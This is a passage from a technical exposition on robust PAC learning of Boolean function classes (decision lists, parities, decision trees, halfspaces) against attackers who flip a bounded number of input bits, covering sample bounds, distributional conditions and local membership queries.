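In ordinary learning, we can reduce k-decision lists to 1-decision lists by treating each test as a new variable. For n = 1,000 and k = 2, this gives two million new bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 21. So the theorem for 1-decision lists would cover an attacker who changes about 21 of the new bits.

But flipping x1 in the original input changes 2,000 of the new bits, far more than 21. These are x1 and x̄1, plus x1 ∧ ℓ and x̄1 ∧ ℓ for each of the 999 currently true literals ℓ on other variables.

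Gourdeau and colleagues give this as the reason the reduction fails. They add that the longer string still has a log-Lipschitz distribution, but this cannot be true for the full set of tests, because a log-Lipschitz distribution gives every string positive probability and a string with x1 = 0 and x1 ∧ x2 = 1 never occurs. Their lemma proves the claim only for clauses that share no variables, which is the only case their argument needs.

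### Where two lists disagree

The proofs therefore work with the original variables. Gourdeau and colleagues illustrate 2-decision lists with

c: (x3, 1), (x1 ∧ x̄5, 0), (x2 ∧ x̄3, 1), (true, 0).

Suppose the learned list is h: (x3, 1), (true, 0). The two lists disagree only on strings that exit c at the third test and h at the second. These strings fail x3, fail x1 ∧ x̄5 and satisfy x2 ∧ x̄3, so they are the strings that satisfy

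x̄3 ∧ (x̄1 ∨ x5) ∧ x2.

Failing a test of at most k literals is the same as satisfying a clause of at most k literals. So for any two k-decision lists and any choice of one exit from each, the strings that take both exits are exactly those that satisfy some k-CNF formula. The error region is the union of these sets of strings over all pairs of exits with different outputs.

For 1-decision lists, every clause is a single literal and the formula is a conjunction. A conjunction that is rarely true must be long, so the attacker can rarely make it true. To extend this argument, we need a measure of length for k-CNF formulas.

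### Covers and matchings

The 2021 proof measures a formula by its covers. A cover is a set of literals that includes at least one literal from every clause, so making the whole cover true satisfies the formula. The difficulty is that some covers contain both a variable and its negation. For example, the formula

φ = (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x1 ∨ x3) ∧ (x̄1 ∨ x4) ∧ (x̄1 ∨ x5)

requires x4 = x5 = 1 if x1 = 1, and x2 = x3 = 1 if x1 = 0. The set {x1, x̄1} is a cover, but no string makes both literals true. If we put 30 variables on each side instead of two, {x1, x̄1} is still a cover, although the formula is now true with probability only 2^(−30) under the uniform distribution.

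Resolution removes such covers. If a formula contains the clauses A ∨ p and B ∨ p̄, every string that satisfies both also satisfies A ∨ B, so adding A ∨ B doesn't change which strings satisfy the formula. Repeating this step until it produces no new clauses gives the resolution closure. This adds x2 ∨ x4, x2 ∨ x5, x3 ∨ x4 and x3 ∨ x5 to φ. Now {x1, x̄1} misses these four clauses, and the smallest covers have three literals, such as {x1, x4, x5}.

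After closure, a minimal cover never contains both p and p̄. If it did, minimality would imply that some clause p ∨ A contains no literal of the cover except p, and some clause p̄ ∨ B contains none except p̄. But the closure also includes A ∨ B, which would then contain no literal of the cover, contradicting the definition of a cover.

So if one of the disagreement formulas has a cover of at most s literals after closure, a random string satisfies it with probability at least η^s, where η = 1/(1+α). If a learned list has standard risk below η^s, then none of its disagreement formulas has a cover this small.

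A formula without a small cover has many clauses that share no variables. A matching is a set of clauses that share no literals. If we cannot add another clause to a matching, its literals form a cover, since any clause containing none of them could be added. Each clause has at most k literals, so the matching must contain at least s/k clauses. Some of these clauses may still share a variable with opposite signs, but each clause can do so with at most k others. We can therefore keep at least s/(k(k+1)) clauses that share no variables.

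To cause an error here, the attacker must make all these clauses true, and each flip can make at most one false clause true. Each clause is false with probability at least η^k, regardless of the others, so the proof for 1-decision lists applies with η^k in place of η. For k = 2 and the uniform distribution, this probability is at least 1/4. If there are 59 such clauses, an attacker with ten flips can make them all true on fewer than 10% of inputs. For single literals, 28 were enough to get the same bound.

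A union bound over all pairs of exits completes the proof, as long as the closure has at most k literals per clause. This is true for k = 2, because resolving two clauses of two literals gives a clause with at most two. It is also true for monotone lists, because their failed tests give clauses made only of negated variables and positive literals occur only in single-literal clauses, so each resolution step shortens a clause.

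For k = 3, however, resolving

(x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3) and (x̄1 ∨ x4 ∨ x5)

gives x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5, which has four literals. Resolving this with x̄2 ∨ x6 ∨ x7 gives five, and in a long formula the clauses can keep growing with n. Long clauses are rarely false, so they do little to stop the attacker, and the bound on the number of examples is no longer polynomial.

### The proof for every fixed k

The 2022 proof does not use resolution. Its first step is to choose clauses, no two of which share a variable, until every other clause shares a variable with a chosen one. Let M be the number of chosen clauses.

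If M is large, the attacker can rarely satisfy all the chosen clauses, for the same reason as before. If M is small, these clauses contain at most kM variables, and we can consider every assignment to them. Every clause of the formula contains at least one of these variables, so fixing their values either makes the clause true or removes at least one of its literals. This leaves a (k−1)-CNF formula, and the remaining variables still have a log-Lipschitz distribution. Repeating the argument eventually leads to conjunctions.

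For φ, we can choose x1 ∨ x2. All other clauses contain x1 or x̄1, so M = 1 and there are four settings to consider:

| x1, x2 | What remains of φ | Strings in this case | Probability (uniform) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | x4 ∧ x5 | x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x4 ∧ x5 | 1/16 |
| 1, 0 | x4 ∧ x5 | x1 ∧ x̄2 ∧ x4 ∧ x5 | 1/16 |
| 0, 1 | x3 | x̄1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 | 1/8 |
| 0, 0 | false | none | 0 |

These cases don't overlap, and their probabilities add up to 1/4, the probability of φ. Each case is therefore at most as likely as φ, so if the standard risk is small, every conjunction is long.

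In the version with 30 variables on each side, the same steps give two conjunctions of 32 literals and one of 31. An attacker with ten flips can make them true with probabilities 0.025, 0.025 and 0.035, so the attacker can satisfy the formula with probability at most 0.086. A direct calculation gives 0.070. The sum is larger because the attacker can sometimes reach more than one conjunction from the same input. (The proof writes an equals sign at this step, but it needs only the upper bound.)

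The resulting theorem is about k-CNF formulas under an α-log-Lipschitz distribution. There are constants C1 to C4, depending only on α and k, such that if a random string satisfies a formula with probability below

C1 ε^C2 min{ε^C3, n^(−C4)},

then an attacker with log n flips can satisfy it with probability at most ε. Gourdeau and colleagues apply this to every pair of exits, with ε divided by a bound on the number of pairs. Rivest's algorithm then needs only enough examples to reach the corresponding standard risk. Since k-decision lists include k-CNF and k-DNF formulas, the result covers those as well.

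One step of the proof undercounts the settings. M clauses of k literals each can contain kM variables, which have 2^(kM) possible settings, but the preprint uses the bound 2^k × 2^M. For four disjoint clauses of two literals each, this bound is 64, but 81 of the 256 settings satisfy all four clauses. Gourdeau repeats the bound in the thesis.

The theorem still holds after the correction. In the case where the proof counts settings, M is at most a constant times the larger of log(1/ε) and log n, so 2^(kM) is still polynomial for fixed k. Carrying the correct count through the induction multiplies the degree of the final polynomial by at most about k!, which is constant for fixed k. For k = 2 under the uniform distribution, the stated sample size is large enough even without the correction, because a later inequality in the proof has a factor of two to spare.

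### How large is the polynomial?

Gourdeau and colleagues report that the number of examples is a polynomial with degree of order 8^k (1+α)^(2k²) in 1/ε and of order k times that in n. For k = 2 and α = 1, the first expression equals 16,384. This simplified formula gives a higher degree than the proof requires. For k = 2, the proof's own recurrence gives a degree of 2,064 in 1/ε and about 12,400 in n.

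The 2021 argument gives a lower degree in 1/ε for the lists it covers. Gourdeau states this degree as k²(1+α)², but the calculation uses 1/(1+α) as the lower bound on the probability that a clause is false, where the lemma requires (1+α)^(−k). The correct degree is k²(1+α)^(2k), which grows exponentially with k. For k = 2 and α = 1, it is 64 instead of 16, still far below 16,384.

Neither argument is useful for the running example. The 2022 proof requires a standard risk of about 10^(−40,000), but under the uniform distribution on 1,000 bits, any rule that is wrong at all has a risk of at least 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), so the learner would have to find the target exactly. With the constants from the recurrence, the requirement becomes weaker than exact learning only when n is above about 230,000. For ten flips and n = 1,000, counting the strings in a Hamming ball works better and shows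 that a standard risk of 2^(−82) is enough. The sample bound for 2-decision lists is then about 1.4 × 10^32 examples, compared with 290 million for ordinary learning at ε = 0.1.

Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that a learner designed for robustness might need fewer examples than Rivest's algorithm run at a tiny error rate. They also ask for lower bounds that depend on k.

Error-correcting codes provide an example. The Hamming code of length seven is a set of 16 seven-bit strings, chosen so that every other seven-bit string is one bit flip away from exactly one of them. A string belongs to the code if it passes three parity checks, each requiring an even number of ones among four particular bits. We can write each check as eight clauses of four literals.

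A rule g is defined on ρ blocks of seven variables and outputs 1 when every block is in the code. It is a 4-CNF formula, so it is also a 4-decision list. A random string satisfies g with probability 8^(−ρ), but an attacker with ρ flips can make any input satisfy it by flipping at most one bit in each block. The robust risk of g against the rule "always 0" is therefore 1. A sample of about 0.69 × 8^ρ examples has an even chance of containing no positive examples. As with the disjoint conjunctions, no learner can guarantee a robust error below 1/2 with more than 75% confidence from a sample of this size.

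For ten flips, this lower bound is 744 million examples, and the construction uses only 70 of the 1,000 bits. The lower bound from disjoint conjunctions of 20 variables was 363,000 examples.

Longer Hamming codes work in the same way. If k is a power of two, blocks of 2k − 1 bits give a k-CNF formula and a lower bound of about (2k)^ρ. When the budget ρ is log n, this bound is of order n² for k = 2, n³ for k = 4 and n⁴ for k = 8. The degree in n must therefore grow at least as fast as log k. This lower bound is still far below the upper bound.

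### Parities and majorities

A parity of 500 variables is not a k-decision list for any k below 500, but it is easy to learn robustly because a learner can identify it exactly.

Gourdeau and colleagues prove this for every log-Lipschitz distribution. Let I be the set of variables that occur in the target parity or the learned parity, but not both. The two parities disagree when an odd number of the variables in I equal 1. If I is not empty, we can fix all but one of its variables, and the last one decides whether the parities disagree. Whatever the fixed values are, the parities disagree with probability at least 1/(1+α). A learned parity with standard risk below 1/(1+α) must therefore be the target.

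Each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination finds a consistent parity quickly. For 1,000 variables and α = 3, the standard sample bound gives about 2,800 examples for 99% confidence. The learned rule is then correct on every input, so the attacker's budget doesn't matter. A wrong parity has robust risk 1 against a single flip, because wherever it agrees with the true parity, flipping a variable that appears in only one of them makes them disagree.

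Gourdeau proves a similar result for majorities under the uniform distribution. A majority rule outputs 1 when more than half of the variables in some odd-sized set equal 1. An irrelevant variable agrees with the label half the time. A relevant one agrees slightly more often, with probability at least 0.5126 when n = 1,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 145,000 examples are enough to classify all 1,000 variables correctly as relevant or irrelevant with 99% confidence. In general, the learner needs on the order of n log(n/δ) examples. The method also works when some variables count negatively, as long as all relevant variables have weights of equal size and the rule compares their weighted sum with zero.

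### Decision trees

A decision tree also tests one variable at a time, but the result of each test determines which variable is tested next. The strings that reach a given leaf are those that satisfy a conjunction, so two trees disagree on a union of conjunctions, one for each pair of leaves with different outputs.

Gourdeau and colleagues use this to bound robust risk in terms of standard risk. Under a log-Lipschitz distribution and a budget of log n, the robust risk between two trees is below ε if their standard risk is below a certain polynomial in ε, 1/n and 1/m, where m is the total number of nodes. The 2021 version requires a standard risk below (1+α)^(−d) for a suitable depth d. In the thesis, Gourdeau corrects the exponent to −2d, because a disagreement can depend on d variables from each tree.

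As with decision lists, counting pairs gives a better bound. Suppose each tree has at most 250 leaves, the distribution is uniform and the attacker can flip ten bits. If the standard risk is below 2^(−54), every disagreement involves at least 55 variables, so the attacker can reach any given disagreement from only about one input in a million. There are at most 62,500 pairs of leaves, so the robust risk is at most 0.064.

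Nobody knows an efficient PAC learning algorithm for decision trees. The obstacle is computation, since a learner with unlimited time could search for the smallest tree that fits the data. For targets with up to 250 leaves, about 4 × 10^19 examples would be enough to reach the standard risk above. Because the definition of a ρ-robust learner doesn't limit running time, decision trees have a ρ-robust learner for a budget of log n, with a sample size polynomial in the size of the target tree.

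Gourdeau and colleagues say their bound applies to monotone decision trees, which O'Donnell and Servedio showed how to learn under the uniform distribution. But the bound compares two trees, so it applies only if the learner also outputs a tree.

### Does every learnable class tolerate log n flips?

The results so far give these thresholds:

| Class | Distributions | Robustness threshold |
|---|---|---|
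| Monotone conjunctions | Log-Lipschitz | log n |
| k-decision lists, k fixed | Log-Lipschitz | log n |
| Decision trees | Log-Lipschitz | log n, with unlimited computing time |
| Parities | Log-Lipschitz | n |
| Majorities | Uniform | n |
| Halfspaces | Uniform | Unknown, at most log n |

In 2021, Gourdeau and colleagues asked whether every efficiently PAC-learnable class tolerates log n flips under the uniform distribution. They saw their results as evidence that it does, and in 2022 they added a result for k-decision lists. Gourdeau still listed the question as open in 2023.

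Longer decision lists and other rules behave the same way for any constant number of flips. A Hamming ball of constant radius contains only polynomially many strings, so a PAC learner can reach any robust error by aiming for a polynomially smaller standard error.

For log n flips, the answer appears to be no if we can choose an artificial class. The example again uses Hamming codes, but with blocks that grow with n. For n = 1,000, take ten blocks of 63 bits, and let g output 1 when every block is in the Hamming code of length 63. A random block is in the code with probability 1/64, so g outputs 1 on a random input with probability 2^(−60). But every block is at most one flip away from the code, so an attacker with ten flips can change any input into one where g outputs 1.

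Let the class contain only g and the rule "always 0". It is PAC-learnable under every distribution, and 53 examples are enough for a standard (non-robust) error of 0.1 with 99% confidence. Evaluating g takes only 60 parity checks. But under the uniform distribution, a sample of 8 × 10^17 examples has about a 50% chance of containing no positive example of g. In that case, the learner gets the same data for both targets. Since the two rules have robust risk 1 against each other, the triangle inequality implies that the learner's output has robust risk at least 1/2 for one of them.

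For larger n, we can use log n blocks of roughly n/log n bits. The probability that g is true is then about (log n / n)^(log n), which shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial. So no ρ-robust learner exists for this class at a budget of log n. The same construction works for any budget that grows with n, however slowly, if we use one block per flip. This construction does not contradict the theorem for k-decision lists, because each parity check covers about half of a block, so k grows with n.

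We can infer little from this example about classes that people would use in practice. Gourdeau and colleagues name halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a cutoff, as the natural next case. This class includes monotone conjunctions, so its robustness threshold cannot be above log n, but it also includes majorities, which tolerate any budget.

Ten flips can have very different effects on two halfspaces. A random string of 1,000 bits has at least 550 ones with probability 0.0009, and an attacker who flips ten bits raises this to only 0.006. Ten flips raise the probability of satisfying the conjunction of 20 variables from one in a million to 0.59. A proof for all halfspaces would have to cover both situations and the cases between them.

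The argument for decision lists does not extend to halfspaces, because the region where two halfspaces disagree is generally not a union of k-CNF formulas for any fixed k. Gourdeau also considers Fourier analysis, which describes a rule by its correlations with all the parity functions. A theorem of Linial and colleagues bounds the standard risk by the error in estimating these correlations. But the attacker can choose a different altered string for each input, so the average over inputs no longer reduces to a sum over correlations.

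More recent papers on halfspaces study related problems. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) uses the uniform distribution on the hypercube, but its adversary corrupts training examples and labels instead of test inputs. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) considers attacks on test inputs, but only for real-valued data.

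## Which property of the distribution is needed?

The log-Lipschitz condition restricts the probability of every string of n bits, but the proof for 1-decision lists uses only two of its consequences, and both concern small groups of bits. Let a pattern be a choice of values for some of the bits. For a suitable depth d, the proof needs the following:

- Short patterns are not too rare. Every pattern of at most 2d bits has probability at least p, for some p that is not too small. A learned list with standard risk below p then agrees with the target on every string that exits both lists within the first d tests.
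- Long patterns are out of reach. The attacker can produce any given pattern of d bits from at most a fraction ε/2 of inputs, so no such pattern is nearly certain. The attacker then rarely gets below depth d in either list.

Any distribution with both properties gives a robust risk of at most ε, whether or not it is log-Lipschitz. Under an α-log-Lipschitz distribution, p is (1+α)^(−2d). Long patterns are out of the adversary's reach because each additional bit fails to match the pattern with probability at least 1/(1+α).

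Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and the other 998 bits are independent fair coin flips. The pattern x1 = 0, x2 = 1 then has probability zero, so a short pattern is too rare. But an attacker who can flip ten bits still can't produce a given long pattern from most inputs. Any 30-bit pattern includes at least 28 of the fair bits, and the attacker can make those 28 match the pattern on only 9% of inputs.

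A single almost constant bit causes the same failure. Suppose x1 equals 1 once in a million inputs. The rule x1 and the rule "always 0" then give different labels only on those inputs, but an attacker can make them differ on every input by setting x1 to 1.

This argument works for any rare pattern of at most ρ bits. The rule that outputs 1 exactly on this pattern and the rule "always 0" are both 1-decision lists. The attacker can always produce the pattern, so the two rules have robust risk 1 against each other. If the pattern has probability p, a sample of about 0.69/p examples has an even chance of not containing it. With this many examples, no learner can guarantee a robust error below 1/2 with more than 75% confidence. Every learner for 1-decision lists therefore needs a distribution in which patterns of up to ρ bits are not too rare. The proof assumes this for patterns of up to 2d bits,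 where 2d is larger than ρ.

### Different classes need different properties

Making every short pattern of bits common is not enough for learning decision lists robustly. Suppose half of all inputs are the all-ones string and the other half are uniformly random. Every pattern of s bits then has probability at least 2^(−s−1). The conjunction of x1 to x500 and the conjunction of x501 to x1000 both output 1 on the all-ones string and 0 on practically every other example, so no sample of feasible size distinguishes them. But an attacker can make them disagree by flipping one bit of the all-ones string. Any learned rule therefore has a robust risk of at least 1/4 against at least one of them.

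Conversely, a distribution can have both properties without being log-Lipschitz. One example is the uniform distribution on strings with an even number of ones, which arises when the last bit is a check digit for the others. Half of all strings have probability zero, so the distribution is not log-Lipschitz for any α. But any 999 of the bits are fair and independent, and the proof for decision lists always uses fewer than that, so the guarantee is the same as under the uniform distribution on all strings.

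Parities behave in the opposite way. Under the distribution on even strings, the parity of x1 to x500 always equals the parity of x501 to x1000, but flipping any one bit makes them differ. The proof for parities requires the last bit to remain random when all the others are fixed, but in an even string the other bits determine it. When half of the inputs are all-ones strings and the rest are uniform, however, a learner can identify a parity exactly, because any two different parities disagree on half of the uniform inputs and so on at least a quarter of all inputs.

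| Distribution | Short patterns not too rare | Long patterns out of reach | 1-decision lists robustly learnable | Parities robustly learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two bits always equal | no | yes | no | no |
| One bit almost constant | no | yes | no | no |
| Half all-ones, half uniform | yes | no | no | yes |
| Uniform on even strings | yes | yes | yes | no |

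(In the row with one almost constant bit, its rarer value has a probability that shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in n. The column for decision lists assumes a budget of log n, although a single flip is enough for each "no".)

### How the guarantee depends on α

Gourdeau and colleagues state how the budget depends on α. If the learner may use r(n) examples, their guarantee for 1-decision lists covers budgets up to

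log r(n) / (4(1+α) log(1+α)).

The factor 1+α comes from the depth at which long patterns are out of reach, and log(1+α) comes from the probability of the rarest short pattern. The table uses n = 1,000 and allows n^10 = 10^30 examples. Its last two columns give the power of n that a budget of log n requires.

| α | Rarest value a bit can have | Flips covered with n^10 examples | Power of n in the proof | Power of n for independent bits |
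|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3 | 32 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 1/10 | less than 1 | 133 | 3.7 |
| 99 | 1/100 | less than 1 | 2,658 | 6.7 |

Even these budgets are optimistic for n = 1,000, because the formula leaves out the accuracy term in the proof. With α = 3 and ε = 0.1, that term alone requires a standard risk of 2^(−768). The formula applies when ε is fixed and n is very large.

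These figures are limits of the proof, and nobody has shown that they apply to every learner. The proof assumes that each literal is true with probability only 1/(1+α) in a short pattern and α/(1+α) in a long one, but these two worst cases cannot both hold for the same independent bit.

If the bits are independent, we can treat both cases together. A literal that is true with probability t multiplies the probability of a conjunction by t and adds 1 − t to the expected number of false literals. The ratio ln(1/t)/(1 − t) is largest when t is as small as possible, at 1/(1+α). A conjunction with probability s therefore has, on average, at least

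α ln(1/s) / ((1+α) ln(1+α))

false literals. The attacker usually fails if this average exceeds ρ by a margin that grows more slowly than ρ itself. Adding up the risk over all pairs of exits, as in the calculation for the uniform distribution, shows that a standard risk of about (1+α)^(−(1+α)ρ/α) is enough, up to lower-order factors.

Disjoint conjunctions give a lower bound with the same exponent. If each bit equals 1 with probability 1/(1+α), conjunctions of about (1+α)ρ/α variables have ρ zeros on average, so the attacker can make them true about half the time. This calculation gives the last column of the table, which omits the factor of about n log n for the number of decision lists. For ten flips and α = 9, ignoring lower-order factors, the required standard risk is about 10^(−11) instead of 10^(−400). The calculation multiplies the probabilities of separate bits, so it does not cover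 correlated bits.

### Rare and correlated words

Awasthi and colleagues justify the condition by treating the frequency of a string as a sign of how natural it is. But if a word appears in 1% of emails, α is at least 99, and correlated words can make it much larger. Suppose "San" and "Francisco" appear together in 1% of emails, but "Francisco" appears without "San" in only one email in a million. Removing "San" then divides the probability by 10,000, so α must be at least 10,000.

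Rare words can greatly increase the number of examples any learner needs. Suppose ten words each appear independently in 1% of emails, and an email is spam exactly when it contains all ten. An attacker who can make ten flips can always insert them, but an email contains all ten with probability only 10^(−20). By the argument for rare patterns, the learner needs at least about 7 × 10^19 examples for any confidence above 75%.

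However, a large α does not make every target difficult. Suppose "free", "prize" and "claim" each appear in 10% of emails, the other 997 words each appear in 1%, and all the words are independent. Again, α is at least 99. If an email is spam exactly when it contains all three common words, one email in a thousand is a positive example, and each irrelevant word is absent from 99% of those. With about 12,000 examples, the elimination algorithm finds the target exactly with 99% confidence, and its rule then remains correct after any number of flips.

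An attacker may also be able to produce a long pattern without doing much harm. If each of the 1,000 listed words appears independently in 1% of emails, an average email contains ten of them, and an attacker with ten flips can delete every listed word from 58% of emails. But about one email in 23,000 already contains none of them, so a learner with a moderately large sample sees the correct label for such emails.

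Some features have hard constraints. If no email may contain more than 200 of the listed words, the distribution cannot be log-Lipschitz, but decision lists may still be learnable because the constraint involves many bits at once. If a group of bits records the sender's country, exactly one of them equals 1, so flipping any one of them produces a string that cannot describe an email, and even some patterns of two bits have probability zero.

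We could delete rare words and merge duplicates before training. But to keep α at 3 or below, every remaining word would have to appear in between a quarter and three quarters of all emails, so we would probably have to delete many of the words that identify spam.

### Log-concave densities

Research on real-valued inputs often assumes a log-concave distribution, a different condition with a similar name. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) defines this as a distribution whose density has a concave logarithm on a convex support. The standard Gaussian distribution is an example, because the logarithm of its density is a constant minus half the squared length of x. The uniform distribution on a solid cube is another.

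A string of independent bits that each equal 1 with probability 1/4 has a log-Lipschitz distribution with α = 3, because flipping one bit changes the log-probability by at most log 3. The slope of a Gaussian's log-density has no such limit, since it keeps growing with distance from the centre.

The log-Lipschitz condition allows separate peaks, which log-concavity rules out. For example, an equal mixture of the distributions with frequencies 1/4 and 3/4 has two clusters of strings, but α is still 3. An equal mixture of two Gaussians with widely separated centres is not log-concave.

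### Stable rules for real inputs

For real inputs, the attacker moves a point x in d-dimensional space by a Euclidean distance of at most r. In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Jane Lange and Arsen Vasilyan measure robustness by the boundary volume of a rule f,

Bdry_r(f) = Pr[ there is a z with length at most r and f(x) ≠ f(x + z) ].

This is the prediction-change risk with Euclidean distance in place of Hamming distance. For a halfspace under the standard Gaussian distribution, this risk is at most about 0.8r.

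The learner is agnostic, meaning that the labels need not follow any halfspace. If opt is the error of the best halfspace, the learner returns a rule with error at most opt + O(ε) and boundary volume O(r + ε). The inputs must have a log-concave distribution that is isotropic (mean zero, with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1) and subgaussian (with tails that shrink at least as fast as a Gaussian's). The running time and the number of examples are d^(Õ(1/ε²)), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Ignoring these factors, this is about 10^300 for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

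The usual agnostic algorithm has a similar running time. It fits a polynomial to the labels and returns the polynomial's sign, which can be very unstable. For example, a tiny change to any one of 100 coordinates may flip the sign of their product. Under a Gaussian distribution, an attacker with r = 0.01 can flip that sign on 55% of inputs, compared with at most 0.8% for a halfspace.

Lange and Vasilyan therefore add constraints that limit how often random noise changes the polynomial's output. They then convert the polynomial into a classifier and flip its label at any point where most random perturbations of that point get the opposite label. This removes small isolated regions that an attacker could otherwise reach.

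The same smoothing would erase a legitimate thin band between two parallel boundaries, so it does not extend to more general rules. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, use a different method to compete with every rule whose boundary volume is at most Kr for all r. Under the standard Gaussian distribution, their learner has error at most opt_K + ε, where opt_K is the lowest error among such rules, and boundary volume O(Kr). It runs in time

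d^(Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴)).

The value of K is constant for halfspaces and balls, O(√log m) for intersections of m halfspaces, and O(d^(1/4)) for convex sets. An extension to strongly log-concave distributions depends on an unproved assumption about polynomial approximation.

The learner fits a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra variable a. Ideally, Q increases with a at least as fast as it can change when x moves. Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r) then bound Q(y, 0) for every y within distance r of x, so if the average gap between these two bounds is small, Q(x, 0) is stable for most x. The algorithm enforces the condition on Q's growth approximately and smooths the result. Lange and colleagues credit the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol with proposing the extra variable.

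Much of the difficulty comes from allowing arbitrary label errors while requiring an error close to opt itself. If a halfspace labels all the data correctly, linear programming finds a consistent halfspace, which automatically has a small boundary volume. The algorithm in *Proper Agnostic Learning* also returns a halfspace in polynomial time under isotropic log-concave distributions, but its error can exceed opt by a constant factor. In *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026), "robust" also refers to label errors, not to altered test inputs.

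### Stability is not agreement with the target

Boundary volume measures whether the learned rule h changes its output, and the exact-in-the-ball risk measures whether h agrees with the target c on the altered input. If h and c agree on x and neither changes within the attacker's reach, they also agree on every altered version of x. Hence

R^E_r(h, c) ≤ Pr[ h(x) ≠ c(x) ] + Bdry_r(h) + Bdry_r(c).

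For halfspaces under a Gaussian distribution, the last term is at most 0.8r, so an accurate and stable rule also has a small exact-in-the-ball risk. But no number of random examples guarantees a risk below about 0.4r. Two halfspaces through the origin at a tiny angle to each other agree on almost every sample, yet the attacker can move any point within r of their boundaries to a place where they disagree. The limit then follows from the triangle inequality.

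On the hypercube, the last term is often large. With ten flips, it is 1 for the three-word spam rule and about 0.59 for a conjunction of 20 variables under the uniform distribution. The attacks are also larger relative to the spread of the data. If we write the bits as −1 and 1, so that each has variance 1, a single flip moves the input a distance of 2, while the theorems for real inputs cover distances below 1.

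A rule can therefore be stable and accurate without being robust. When the target is a conjunction of 20 variables, the rule "always 0" has zero boundary volume and almost no standard error, but flipping up to ten bits of each input can make it wrong on 59% of inputs.

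## Does it help to let the learner ask questions?

The learners so far have used only random examples. A membership query lets the learner choose a string and get its true label, which makes monotone conjunctions easy to learn. For each variable, the learner queries the string with that variable set to 0 and all the others set to 1. The label is 0 if the target contains that variable and 1 otherwise. For n = 1,000, this takes 1,000 queries and no random examples. The learner then knows the target exactly, so its rule withstands any number of flips under any distribution.

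Any method needs at least 1,000 queries in the worst case, because each answer is a single bit and there are 2^1000 possible targets. If the target contains only three of the 1,000 variables, about 30 queries are enough, since the learner can set whole blocks of variables to 0 and find each relevant one by binary search.

For the spam filter, these queries would be emails containing nearly all of the 1,000 listed words. Nobody could say whether such an email is spam. Awasthi and colleagues cite Lang and Baum's experiments on handwritten characters, in which many of the images an algorithm asked about looked meaningless to people. Labels for such inputs are likely to be wrong.

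### Questions about nearby inputs

Awasthi and colleagues therefore proposed local membership queries, which can differ from some random example by at most λ flips, where λ is a fixed number called the query radius. A radius of 0 gives ordinary PAC learning, and a radius of n allows any query. Their example is a learner that predicts a diagnosis from patient records. A record invented from scratch may look like gibberish to a doctor, but a real record with a few changed entries probably makes sense.

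In ordinary learning, such queries can save a lot of computation. Awasthi and colleagues use queries with a radius of order log n to learn polynomial-size decision trees in polynomial time under product distributions whose bits are not too biased. Their algorithms fit polynomials instead of building trees, so the earlier bound on the robust risk between two trees does not apply to their output.

Local membership queries also make parities very easy to learn. Gourdeau notes that one random example and n queries of radius 1 are enough, because flipping a variable changes the label exactly when the parity contains it.

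### Why more labels are not enough

Conjunctions are harder, because the exponential dependence on the budget seen in learning without queries remains even when the learner can ask them. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* shows this for general conjunctions, which may contain negated variables, under the uniform distribution. For every budget ρ from 2 to n/4 and every query radius, 2^ρ random examples together with 2^(ρ−1) membership queries are not enough for a ρ-robust learner.

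The proof fixes two disjoint sets of 2ρ variables and considers all conjunctions that use every variable of one set. Each variable can appear as itself or negated, so there are 2^(2ρ) conjunctions on each set and 2^(4ρ) pairs. Any string satisfies exactly one conjunction on each set. If the string has label 0 under both rules in a pair, this excludes one conjunction on each set, and with them at most 2 × 2^(2ρ) pairs. It makes no difference whether the string was a random example or a query, or how far the query was from an example. After 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries, at least a fraction

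1 − 3 × 2^(−ρ)

of the pairs still fits a run of labels that are all 0. For ρ ≥ 2 this is at least 1/4.

If we choose a pair at random, every label is therefore 0 under both rules with probability at least 1/4. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because those answers are all the same. Exchanging 0 and 1 in some positions leaves the uniform distribution unchanged, so the rest of the proof is the same as for two monotone conjunctions without queries. The learner's expected robust risk is at least a positive constant.

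The same count gives a stronger bound than the theorem states. For ten flips, the theorem covers 1,024 examples and 512 queries, but half of the pairs remain after 2^18 (about 262,000) labels. If the conjunctions have 27 variables each, half of the pairs remain after 2^25 (about 34 million) labels, and the attacker can still separate the two rules often enough to defeat a target error of 0.1. So no learner can guarantee a robust error of 0.1 with more than 75% confidence from that many labels, however it divides them between examples and queries.

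Membership queries help once the learner has a positive example. The learner can then identify the target by flipping each bit in turn, which takes n queries of radius 1. If the target has at most 27 variables, about 620 million random examples include a positive one with 99% confidence. If it has more, the attacker can rarely make the target true. So 1,000 queries reduce the number of examples needed from the elimination algorithm's 3.1 billion to 620 million, and almost all the remaining effort goes into finding one positive example.

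### Monotone conjunctions and the query radius

The argument does not cover monotone conjunctions, because each set of variables forms only one monotone conjunction and the all-ones string satisfies them all. Gourdeau leaves open whether a learner could learn this class with far fewer than 2^ρ local membership queries.

The answer seems to depend on the radius. A typical random string has about n/2 zeros, so a radius slightly above n/2 lets the learner reach the all-ones string and finish with about n queries. For a small radius, we can hide the target by choosing its variables at random. Take n = 1,000, a radius of ten and 10,000 random examples. With probability about 99%, no example has more than 575 ones, so no query has more than 585. A conjunction of 27 randomly chosen variables is true on such a query with probability at most 4 × 10^(−7). Even after half a million queries, there is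 at least a 50% chance that every label is 0 under both of two disjoint conjunctions chosen this way. By the triangle inequality, the learner then cannot guarantee a robust error of 0.1 with more than 75% confidence.

The same calculation works for any radius that is a fixed fraction of n, provided the fraction is below 1/2. The required number of labels still grows exponentially with the budget, but more slowly when the radius is larger.

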